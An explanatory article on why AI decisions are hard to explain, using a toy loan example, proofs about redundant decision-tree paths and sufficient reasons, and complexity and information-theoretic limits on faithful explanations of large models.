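# Why machine decisions are hard to explain: model size, unfamiliar features and the limits of rule traces

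## What an explanation has to do, for a learned model and for a set of rules

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to explain to people why a computer system produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals and public offices use such systems to decide or advise on loans, diagnoses and benefits, and the people affected often want to know why. A *rule-based system* is a program that decides by applying if-then rules that people have written. A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called *parameters*, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit the data. Large learned models have billions of parameters. Both types of system are hard to explain, though for different reasons. A toy example with made-up numbers is enough to show most of these reasons.

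### One loan, two systems

An applicant asks a lender for £10,000. Debt repayments take 44 per cent of her income, she has been in her job for one year, and she has missed one payment in the past year. These four facts are the *input features*, the properties of the case that a system uses. The lender's rule-based system has five rules and grants any loan that they do not refuse:

1. If debt repayments take more than 40 per cent of income, the debt burden is high.
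2. If the applicant has been in the job for less than two years, employment is short.
3. If the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, the file carries a warning.
4. If the debt burden is high and employment is short, refuse the loan.
5. If the file carries a warning and the loan is above £20,000, refuse the loan.

A rule engine, the program that applies these rules, keeps a list of known facts and compares it with the conditions of every rule. When all the conditions of a rule hold, the engine applies the rule, adds its conclusion to the list and compares again, until it reaches a decision or no more rules apply. Here rules 1, 2 and 3 apply straight away. Their conclusions satisfy the conditions of rule 4, and the engine refuses the loan. It can then print the rules it applied, each with the facts that triggered it. This record is a *rule trace*, or an *audit log* when the lender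 keeps it for inspection. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list the rules behind a diagnosis in much the same way.

The lender's other system is a network of three artificial neurons, trained on past loans. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the products, adds one more parameter and passes on the total. With the loan counted in tens of thousands of pounds, neuron A computes:

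(5 × 0.44) − (0.6 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) − 0.9 = 1.4

Had the total been negative, the neuron would have passed on zero. That cut-off lets a network represent relationships that are not straight lines. Neuron B works identically with other parameters (−3, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, then 1.6 added at the end) and arrives at 0.48. The output neuron, which has no cut-off, combines the two:

(1.5 × 1.4) − (2 × 0.48) − 0.5 = 0.64

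The lender refuses any loan that scores above zero, so the network's score also leads to a refusal here. A printout of the network can show only its thirteen parameters, the four inputs and the values 1.4, 0.48 and 0.64, and none of these corresponds to "the debt burden is high". The activity of neuron A is an *internal feature*, a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for some property of the input or task. It rises with debt and missed payments and falls with time in the job, so a person might call it financial strain, but that name is a guess made afterwards.

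### Faithful and comprehensible

An explanation is *faithful* when it correctly describes what made the system decide as it did. It is *comprehensible* when its intended reader can understand and use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) lists the two as separate principles for explainable systems. The loan example shows why one does not guarantee the other.

The thirteen parameters and the sums above are an entirely faithful explanation. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) points out that anyone with access to a network can give a complete explanation of it by revealing every operation and parameter. The applicant could do nothing with such an explanation. A patient reader might get through thirteen numbers, but reading a billion at one a second would take more than thirty years.

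Suppose the lender tells her, "The amount you asked for was too large." This explanation is clear and believable, but false for both systems. Rule 4 does not use the amount, and the network would refuse her a loan of any size. If she believed the letter, she would reapply for £5,000 and be refused again.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe how easily a system could produce such letters. A developer can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and its output will sound like a good explanation whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it in weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The same worry applies to a *chain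 of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and to newer tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description of the model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could be unfaithful.

Readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer, because a reader who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and their results would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with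 how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness should be judged as a strict yes or no. An explanation that leaves anything out will fail to match the model on some inputs, so they would rather ask how faithful it is, and for which cases.

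Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, hold that the two demands almost always conflict. A complete trace of a network with millions of nodes would be far too complex to understand, and in their view any simplification gives up some faithfulness. That seems right for an account of the whole system, but the conflict can ease a good deal when the question is about one decision. Weld and Bansal compare this smaller task to a doctor who gives the reasons for one patient's diagnosis instead of passing on all her medical knowledge. Mathematically, the explainer fixes some of the inputs and simplifies what is left. If the applicant's debts, missed payment and loan stay as they are, the whole network reduces to:

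score = 2.34 − (1.7 × years in the job)

She can see from this formula that the score drops below zero at about 1.4 years in the job. The formula is exact for her case up to about 3.3 years, where neuron A reaches its cut-off. It does not apply to applicants whose other facts differ, and a lender who wanted to check the system for unfair treatment would need much more.

### Four answers to "why was I refused?"

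A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that together fix the outcome, whatever the other facts are, and that are all needed to do so. Under the rules, the applicant's sufficient reason is that debts take 44 per cent of her income and that she has been in her job for one year. The missed payment is not part of it, even though rule 3 appears in the trace. For the network, the missed payment is part of the sufficient reason, because without it her score would have been −0.71 and she would have got the loan.

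A *contrastive explanation* says what would have had to differ for another outcome. The rules would have granted the loan if the applicant had spent one more year in her job, and the network would have granted it after five more months. Weld and Bansal, drawing on Tim Miller's review of psychological research, observe that people who ask "why" nearly always have an alternative in mind, which they often leave unspoken. In their example, a program identifies a bird as an indigo bunting. Pointing to the bird's blue colour helps someone who expected a chickadee, but not someone who wonders why the program did not identify it as a pair of denim trousers. The loan applicant may likewise be asking why she was refused when her neighbour was not, and a list of changes to her own finances would not answer that question.

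*Feature attribution* is a method that scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. A simple version replaces her facts, one at a time, with those of a typical borrower (a debt share of 30 per cent, five years in the job, no missed payments and the same loan) and measures how far the network's score falls. It falls by 5.30 for time in the job, 1.89 for the debt share and 1.35 for the missed payment. These add up to 8.54, but replacing all of them together lowers the score by only 6.74, because five years in the job already takes neuron A to zero and the other changes cannot push it lower. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of such contributions, without endorsing it, among the assumptions behind attribution methods, and it fails in this network of three neurons.

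A *justification* gives the reasons for having a rule. The trace shows that the system applied the rule because 44 is more than 40, but not why the limit is 40. The limit may be based on the lender's records of past defaults, a regulator's order or habit. For a learned model, the reasons lie in the training data and its builders' choices. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water, without mentioning the valley.

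### Too complex to follow, or too strange to accept

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two complaints about models that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can practically inspect them. A model is *nonintuitive* when a person can follow it but cannot make sense of the relationships it relies on.

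Their test for inscrutability is whether a person can run the model in her head and turn inputs into the right outputs. Weld and Bansal ask only that she can predict how a change in one feature would change the output. Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that affect this: whether the output changes at a steady rate, whether it always moves in the same direction, whether it changes without sudden jumps, and how many variables the model has. Even the toy systems cause some trouble. The rules produce a sudden jump, since an applicant new to her job gets the loan at 40 per cent and is refused it at 41.

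Nonintuitiveness is a different problem. For an applicant with the same debts and missed payment but five years in her job, the network's score falls as the requested loan grows to £60,000, then rises for larger loans. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this from the thirteen parameters, but it is hard to say why asking for more money should make a borrower look safer.

Weld and Bansal recount a real case of the same sort. Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia, using a type of model that doctors could inspect feature by feature. In the model, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, the reverse of what physicians would expect. When the researchers checked the data, they concluded that asthma patients typically received prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems. Inspecting the model exposed the odd pattern, but the reason for it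 lay in how hospitals treat patients.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that inscrutability and nonintuitiveness need different remedies. The first calls for a usable description of the model's rules, and the second for an explanation of why the model has those rules, which they would look for in records of how people developed it. One could instead allow only features with an obvious bearing on the outcome, but this would exclude true patterns that nobody would have imagined, and they think machine learning is most valuable where it finds such patterns.

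Their scheme adapts an earlier one by Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 traced the opacity of algorithms to three roots. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), these are deliberate secrecy, the public's inability to read code, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Publishing a system's code would deal with the secrecy, and teaching people to read code or giving them expert help would deal with the inability to read it, but the mismatch would remain. People reason with a few named categories at a time, whereas training adjusts all of a model's parameters together so that the outputs fit the data. Nothing in that procedure requires any parameter, or any value inside the network, to correspond to a category that people use.

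### Three obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is size. Sarkar describes an explanation as a lossy compression of the model's computation. A reader can take in only so much, so an explanation of fixed length must leave out more as models grow. He also gives the best reason for hope, which is that the parameters may be the wrong level of description. Physicists, for example, model much of the behaviour of fluids with equations that ignore individual particles. Whether large networks allow a similar simplification is an empirical question.

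Unfamiliar features can prevent an explanation even when a model is small enough to follow. Selbst and Barocas consider this less of a concern for credit, where experts usually choose inputs with plain names, such as length of employment. In image recognition the inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually, and Weld and Bansal say deep networks are inscrutable because nobody knows what their internal features denote. To find out, researchers can train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active items from a large dictionary. The items still need names, and people may not have words for them.

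A rule-based system can avoid both of these difficulties, since its authors wrote every rule in terms they already knew. However, its trace lists steps without giving the reasons for them. The applicant's trace includes a warning about a missed payment that did not affect the result, but it omits the lender's reason for setting the threshold at 40 per cent, which is the one thing she might want to dispute.

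## Proofs about decision trees: the steps taken are not the reasons

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. Training algorithms usually choose the questions, so most decision trees are learned models, but anyone can read one as a set of if-then rules. The questions asked about a case before the decision, together with their answers, form its *path*. A path is the simplest kind of rule trace, consisting of one rule and the facts that triggered it.

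Decision trees have a reputation as the most readable learned models. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "trees rate an A+" for interpretability. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes this remark and disputes it. Trees are a useful test of rule traces because they can be small and their questions can use plain words, so the other two obstacles, model size and unfamiliar features, hardly arise. If the path through such a tree still explains the decision badly, the problem is the rule trace itself.

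### Five tests, two facts that mattered

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, examine a tree that other researchers had trained on tic-tac-toe boards. Its five input features record whether X occupies the centre (x1), the top left corner (x2), the bottom right (x3), the bottom left (x4) and the top right (x5). Each feature is 1 if X is there and 0 if not. The tree works like this:

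- If x1 = 1, the answer is yes.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the tree tests x3, and the answer is no when x3 = 0.
- In every remaining case the tree tests x4 and, if x4 = 0, also x5. The answer is yes if either is 1, and otherwise no.

Take a board with the values (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). It passes through all five tests and the answer is yes. The path lists five facts, and each of them is correct. But two of them, x3 = 1 and x5 = 1, guarantee a yes whatever the other three are:

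- With x1 = 1, the answer is yes at the first test.
- With x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the tree skips x3 and tests x4. If x4 = 1 the answer is yes, and if x4 = 0 the tree tests x5, which is 1, so the answer is again yes.
- With x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the tree tests x3. Since x3 is 1, the tree goes on to x4 and, if necessary, x5, with the same result.

Neither fact can be dropped. If x3 were 0, the tree would return no at the third test, and if x5 were 0, it would return no at the fifth. The sufficient reason is therefore x3 = 1 and x5 = 1, and the other three tests are redundant.

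The redundant facts lengthen the explanation and can also mislead the reader. Someone who takes the path as a list of grounds for the answer could conclude that it helped to have no X in the centre, when an X there would have produced a yes immediately. On the first, second and fourth tests the board missed a chance of a yes, but the path lists those results alongside the facts that secured the yes. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one redundant feature.

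Another tree that Izza and colleagues analyse predicts whether an offender will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the tree tests the number of prior offences, then age, then juvenile crimes, then prior offences again, and predicts reoffending. The path includes the absence of juvenile crimes, which does not affect the result. The remaining conditions are an age of 25 or less and two or three prior offences. The upper limit of three, which comes from the first test, is also unnecessary, because a person with four or more prior offences gets the same prediction by a shorter path. An offender who read "two or three" might wrongly think that a longer record would have changed the prediction.

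### Why a smaller tree does not solve the problem

Even the smallest possible tree can have redundant tests, so poor training isn't their only cause. Izza and colleagues prove this with a simple task, in which the correct answer is yes whenever at least one of m features is 1.

Any tree for this task first tests some feature. If that feature is 1, the answer is yes. If it is 0, the tree must still test whether any of the other m − 1 features is 1, which is the same task with one feature fewer. The argument repeats until no features are left, so whatever order the tree uses, one of its paths runs through m − 1 zeros and ends with a single 1. For a case on that path, the final 1 is a sufficient reason by itself, so the path is m times as long as the reason. Since m can be any number, this ratio has no upper limit. The proof covers every tree that always gives the correct answer, including the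 smallest.

The reason is easy to find in this example. If a lender refuses anyone with at least one of 20 warning signs, an applicant can skim nineteen lines marked "no" and find the one marked "yes". The reason is harder to find with the function in the 2020 paper, where the features come in pairs and the answer is yes if both members of any pair are 1. With two pairs and the case (1, 0, 1, 1), standard training programs produce a tree whose path tests all four features. The second pair is the sufficient reason. The path also contains x1 = 1, which seems to support a yes but contributes nothing, because its partner is 0. With more pairs, the path can grow to include every feature, while the sufficient reason still contains only two.

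Some trees avoid the problem. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has no redundancy exactly when every path is a sufficient reason, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a tree.

### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on 67 public data sets, each with between 2 and 58 features and between 87 and 58,000 cases. They used Interpretable AI, a recent tool designed to produce readable trees, with a limit of six tests per path. They also used Incremental Tree Induction, a well-known older program, with its option for trimming unhelpful branches turned on. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9 per cent of those in the Incremental Tree Induction trees contained redundant features.

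The share of redundant paths varied widely between data sets. In the Interpretable AI trees, 73 per cent of the paths were redundant for a set of loan data and 86 per cent for a set of car evaluations, but none of the 61 paths for one set of handwritten digits were redundant. The redundant paths covered 20.1 per cent of all possible inputs for the first program and 37.7 per cent for the second. Actual applicants or patients may cluster on a few paths, so these figures do not measure how many people would receive an explanation with unnecessary steps.

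Paths in shallow trees usually contain few unnecessary features. On the redundant paths of the loan tree, about a quarter of the features were unnecessary, which is one or two in a path of at most six tests. Deep trees have much more redundancy. One tree for thyroid data had a path of 40 tests, but the sufficient reasons within it used only five or six features. Comparing tests with features overstates the redundancy somewhat, because long paths test some features repeatedly. For example, a path might test whether a hormone level is below 10, then below 5, then above 2, which a person could merge into one range. The researchers also picked these paths as examples from data that require deep trees, so they do not represent the average.

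Izza and colleagues list 24 decision trees from textbooks and research papers, each with at least one redundant path. One textbook tree has only two tests, first whether y is above 0.73 and then whether x is above 0.64, and passing either gives the class "cross". A point that fails the first test and passes the second is a cross because of the second alone. Trees from programs that search for the smallest accurate tree also had redundant paths, between 55 and 75 per cent of the total. The tic-tac-toe tree came from one of these programs.

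### Removing the redundant tests

A program can quickly remove the unnecessary features from a path. One method from Izza and colleagues starts with all the features on the path fixed and releases them one at a time, letting each take any value. After each release, the program searches the tree for a route to a different answer that agrees with the features still fixed. If it finds one, it fixes the feature again; otherwise, it leaves the feature out. On the tic-tac-toe board, releasing x1, x2 and x4 opens no route to the answer "no", but releasing x3 or x5 does.

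Cleaning paths is fast enough that computing time does not justify giving people the raw path. The running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. Cleaning every path of an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average on a laptop, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. For Incremental Tree Induction, the average was 0.29 seconds and the longest time was 5.4 seconds.

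The method treats every combination of facts as possible, including a 20-year-old who has held a job for fifteen years. If a system's owners know that some combinations never occur, a sufficient reason could be even shorter. Another version of the method can account for such restrictions.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A reader can still inspect a small tree as a whole, and someone who has the entire tic-tac-toe tree can work out what mattered, as in the check above. But an applicant who receives only her own path can't tell which facts were necessary, because that depends on branches her case never entered.

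### Too many reasons to report

Cleaning a path yields one sufficient reason, but a case may have others. On a board with the values (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), the tic-tac-toe tree has four: x2 and x4, x2 and x5, x3 and x4, or x3 and x5. The tree tests only x1, x2 and x4 before it answers, so it never checks x3 or x5, even though their values guarantee a yes. Izza and colleagues prefer "x2 and x4", which uses only features tested on the path. This seems right for anyone who wants a faithful account of the decision, because those two values guarantee the outcome and the program used both.

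The number of sufficient reasons can grow extremely fast as a tree gets deeper. This happens when the tree never uses the same feature twice and, for the case being explained, both branches of every question lead to the same answer. A sufficient reason can then either fix the answer to the first question and add a reason from the branch the case takes, or leave the first question open and combine a reason from each branch. If each branch has *a* reasons, the first option gives *a* reasons and the second gives *a*², so the whole tree has *a* + *a*². A tree with one question has 1 reason, and trees with two to six questions on every path have 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

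Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that the number of sufficient reasons for a decision can grow exponentially even in shallow trees. They also counted the reasons in trees trained on 90 data sets, with no limit on depth. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, and two of those reasons that they compared differed in many pixels. The median case in a set of loan data had about 459 trillion. In the compas data set, the median was only 16 and the maximum 444.

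Nobody can read 459 trillion reasons, so someone has to choose which to report, and an obvious choice is the shortest. Finding a shortest reason is *NP-hard*, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this. In the experiments, however, the search usually took less than a second. A case can also have exponentially many shortest reasons, although the median loan case had only three.

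Another option is to summarise the sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues call a feature *necessary* if it belongs to every sufficient reason and *relevant* if it belongs to at least one, and a program can find both groups quickly. In their example, a tree identifies Cattleya orchids, and one plant has fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves and sympodial growth, in which side shoots continue the growth of the plant. The path lists all four traits. One sufficient reason is fragrance and sympodial growth, and the other is the leaves, the large flowers and sympodial growth. Sympodial growth is therefore the only necessary feature, but it isn't enough by itself to make the plant a Cattleya. The loan cases had a median of eight necessary features and 226 relevant ones.

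Whoever chooses which sufficient reason to report can also hide the others. A lender could explain a refusal with a reason that cites missed payments and leave out another that cites the applicant's neighbourhood. All the sufficient reasons are true, so an auditor who checked the refusal letter against the tree would find nothing false in it.

Contrastive explanations are easier to list in trees. Each path to a different answer supplies at most one, so a program can list them all in polynomial time, which means the time does not grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) has two, changing x3 or changing x5. The median loan case had 157, too many to put in a letter but few enough to search for a change the applicant could make.

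### Lists and sets of rules

Many rule-based systems are more like lists than trees. In a *decision list*, the program checks the rules in order, and the first one that applies decides the case. In a *decision set*, the order does not matter. The program gives one answer if any rule applies and a default answer if none does. The lender's rules in the loan example amount to a decision set with two rules for refusal and a default of granting the loan.

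Redundant conditions can appear here too. Suppose the lender refuses applicants with high debts and short employment, and later adds a rule that refuses those with short employment whose debts are not high. Short employment is now enough for a refusal. The trace for an applicant with high debts and short employment will still list both conditions, because it records only the rule that applied. Someone has to compare that rule with the added one, which did not apply, to discover that her debts made no difference.

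With two rules, it is easy to check whether a condition can be dropped. With hundreds, someone must check whether the other rules together cover every case that dropping it would let in, and no quick general method is known. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding even one sufficient reason is *co-NP-hard* for a single decision list or decision set, which in practice makes it as difficult as an NP-hard problem. This holds even if each rule has only a few conditions. For a single decision tree, the same task takes polynomial time. Rules that look simpler than a tree can therefore be harder to explain properly, although trees lose this advantage when many of them decide by majority vote.

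These results are about the worst case, and the task may be easy for a particular set of rules. Ordyniak and colleagues also show that it becomes manageable when there are few rules, even if there are many features. Contrastive explanations for lists and sets are also hard to find in general, but a program can find short ones by trying every small change and running the rules again. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are only 1,275 ways to change one or two of them.

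## Proofs about large learned models: how long a full explanation must be

A path through a decision tree may mislead its reader, but it is usually short enough to read. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) calculate how long it would take to read a large learned model. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, with an average of 4.6 letters a word. At seven bits a letter, someone who read day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits. A model with a billion parameters, which is small for 2026, normally stores each parameter in 16 bits, so reading all 16 billion bits would take about four years.

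At this generous pace of about eight parameters a second, a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 4,000 years to read. Storing the numbers less precisely does not help much. At only four bits each, 7 billion parameters still fill 28 billion bits, which would take seven years to read. Memorising them is even less realistic. The record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000, which is about as much information as 15,000 parameters.

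### Long models with short descriptions

A large parameter count alone does not show that a full explanation must be long, because the model may have a much shorter description than the list of its parameters. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the characters 01 repeated a million times, a string of two million characters that one line of code can produce. Similarly, a network with a billion parameters might only add two numbers, in which case "it adds the two numbers" would be a full account of its outputs.

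*Kolmogorov complexity* makes this idea exact by defining an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The repeated string has low complexity, while a long record of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the object.

Most objects have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits. However, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. A short description proves that an object's complexity is low, but someone who fails to find one usually can't prove that the complexity is high.

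Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, written C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. If x is a long text and y is the same text in capital letters, C(y | x) is small, even though y may be complex by itself.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all of these conditions at once:

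- The environment is complex, so the right outputs have a high complexity even for someone who has the inputs.
- The system performs well, so it gives the right outputs a high probability.
- The explanation is short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes.

Research on proofs about large learned models uses shortness in place of comprehensibility, which nobody has managed to define mathematically. A short explanation may still be incomprehensible, but a person can't take in one that is too long.

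The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Suppose Bob has the input x, and Ann wants to send him an output y in as few bits as possible. She first sends a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, from which Bob calculates the probability of every possible output. She then sends y in a code that gives likelier outputs shorter codewords. An output with a probability of 1/8 needs about three bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 needs about ten. The explanation and the codeword together tell Bob what y is, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that outputs y from x.

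In words, the length of the codeword plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the output given the input, apart from small corrections. In symbols:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to output y, so −log₂ Q(y | x) is roughly the length of the codeword, which is short when that probability is high. The explanation e has |e| characters, each of which takes up to L bits to store. The second logarithm covers the few bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs and outputs. If the outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the codewords are short and the explanation has to supply the remaining bits.

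The result applies to any explanation that can be written as a string of characters. It also covers explanations of a model's internal activity, because that activity can count as part of the output.

### How much length the theorem requires

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A program can always output y by containing a copy of it, so C(y | x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. For a 500-word chatbot answer (about 16,000 bits at seven bits a letter), the theorem would require an explanation of at most about 500 words, which takes two minutes to read. For a loan decision, the output is a single bit, grant or refuse, so the theorem requires practically nothing.

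Even for long outputs, the codeword may account for most of the complexity. A chatbot asked for a poem could write any of a vast number of poems, so even an excellent model assigns each one a tiny probability. The codeword for any one poem is then long, and the explanation may not have to be. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this possibility but reply that codeword length and complexity are not close in general.

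The inequality gives a stronger bound when a model reliably recalls something that nobody could work out. Suppose a model answers a question with the right ten-digit telephone number, whose digits follow no pattern and so contain about 33 bits. The model gives the number a probability close to 1, so the codeword has almost no length and the explanation must supply the 33 bits. But "it answers with this number", followed by the ten digits, is a complete explanation of the response, and anyone can read it.

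Suzuki and Wang note that a complete explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input, but this again sets a minimum of only about the length of an output. Applying their argument to many outputs together gives a stronger result. If a model can reproduce a million unrelated ten-digit telephone numbers, a full explanation of it must contain all of them, and reading those ten million digits would take about six days without a break. Language models can reproduce enormous numbers of unrelated facts, so a complete explanation of such a model is very probably too long for anybody to read. This conclusion depends on how much the model has learned that follows no simpler pattern, which nobody can calculate. Suzuki and Wang also present the complexity of language as a hypothesis, based on the historical evidence that programs did not generate text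 well until large language models arrived.

The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. It does not cover an explanation that gives every probability to within one percentage point, and Suzuki and Wang leave such approximations to future work. They still recommend that governments design rules for AI on the premise that explanations will always be unfaithful to some degree. That seems sensible for a full account of a language model, but the theorem gives no reason to expect inexact explanations of single decisions with simple outputs. For example, the one-line formula for the loan applicant's score was exactly right for her case.

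### The work of finding an explanation

A short explanation may exist and still be very hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. Its example is a journal whose program has rejected a paper. The editor could give the author a contrastive explanation, that removing two formulas and improving the motivation would be enough to get the paper accepted. He could give a sufficient reason, that any paper with more than ten pages in small type is rejected. Or he could say that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that do not cite the journal, which requires counting cases.

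Computer scientists sort such questions into classes by difficulty. Questions that a program can answer in polynomial time are the easiest of those here. The other classes are:

- *NP* contains questions where a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One example is whether changing at most five features can reverse a decision. Given the right five changes, a program can confirm the answer by running the model once, but finding them may take exponential time.
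- *co-NP* contains questions where a program can quickly check the evidence for a "no". One example is whether a given set of ten facts guarantees the outcome, since a single counterexample settles the matter.
- *Σ₂ᵖ* (pronounced "sigma two p") includes questions where even checking a proposed solution is a co-NP problem. One example is whether any set of ten facts guarantees the outcome.
- *#P* ("sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many combinations of the remaining facts lead to the same outcome.

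A question is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most researchers believe that the hardest questions in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than anything in NP or co-NP, and that #P is harder still.

The difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ is large in practice for a program that tries every possibility. A case with 50 yes-or-no features has about ten billion sets of ten facts. To confirm that one of those sets guarantees the outcome, the program might have to try all of the roughly one trillion combinations of values for the other 40 features.

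Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, networks of neurons, and single neurons, which add up weighted features and check the total against a threshold. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to *ensembles*, in which several models vote on each case. The table combines both groups' results for models with yes-or-no features.

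| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single neuron | Network | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
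| How many cases that share these facts get a "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Single neurons are easy to explain because each feature always changes the total by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least five points, and an applicant has four warning signs worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, for a total of ten. To find a smallest sufficient reason for the refusal, a program adds up the warning signs from largest to smallest until they reach five points, which takes two. To find the smallest change that would reverse the refusal, it removes them in the same order until the total drops below five, which also takes two. In a network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so no single ranking works for both tasks.

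These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or single neurons. They do not settle whether trees or single neurons are easier, because single neurons are easier for questions about the smallest sufficient reason and trees are easier for counting. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under a standard type of assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for some deep networks than for shallower ones, for instance with 36 layers instead of six. They do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability.

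### Several simple models voting

Many of the most widely used models for tables of data, including random forests and XGBoost, are ensembles of decision trees. A reader can follow any one of the trees, but Bassan and colleagues show that voting makes the decisions much harder to explain. Even when every tree has a fixed, small size, the decisions remain hard to explain if the number of trees can grow.

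Reducing the number of trees does help. Questions that take polynomial time for one tree also take polynomial time for a small, fixed number of trees, because a program can go through every combination of paths and look up the vote for each. Three trees with 100 paths each have one million combinations, whereas 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰.

Linear models, which add up weighted features as a single neuron does, become hard to explain as soon as two of them vote. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of large whole numbers add up to exactly a million is NP-complete. One linear model can test whether the total of the chosen numbers is above a million, and another can test whether it is below. If both answer "no", the total is exactly a million. Anyone who could quickly tell whether every choice of numbers gets at least one "yes" could therefore quickly solve the original problem.

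### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other facts, however unlikely, so it can be long. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a loan applicant whose approval has a strict sufficient reason with six conditions, including her citizenship and the age of her account. Another applicant who matches her on income and low debt ratio would have only a 2 per cent chance of being refused. A shorter explanation with a known error rate may be more useful, because psychologists have found that most people can handle only four or five interacting variables at a time.

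Allowing exceptions makes the explanation harder to compute. Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who are new to their jobs and have no guarantor. Half of all applicants are new to their jobs, and half of both the new and the established workers have a guarantor. An applicant who is new to her job and has a guarantor gets the loan. Without knowing either fact, the chance that she gets it is 75 per cent. Learning that she is new to her job lowers the chance to 50 per cent, and then learning that she has a guarantor raises it to 100 per cent.

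A program can find a strict sufficient reason by dropping facts one at a time, because a set that fails to guarantee the outcome will still fail after losing another fact. This method doesn't work for probabilistic reasons, because a set that fails can succeed after losing a fact. If the explanation only has to be right 70 per cent of the time, "new to her job" fails, but saying nothing succeeds. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites an earlier proof that finding a probabilistic reason with no unnecessary facts is NP-hard even for one decision tree. Finding the shortest is harder still for networks, because a program must search for a set of facts and also count the exceptions to it. Fast methods also can't guarantee an explanation reasonably close to the shortest. Koriche and colleagues report earlier results that, for a model with d features, getting within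 a factor of almost d of the shortest explanation is NP-hard, for trees as well as networks.

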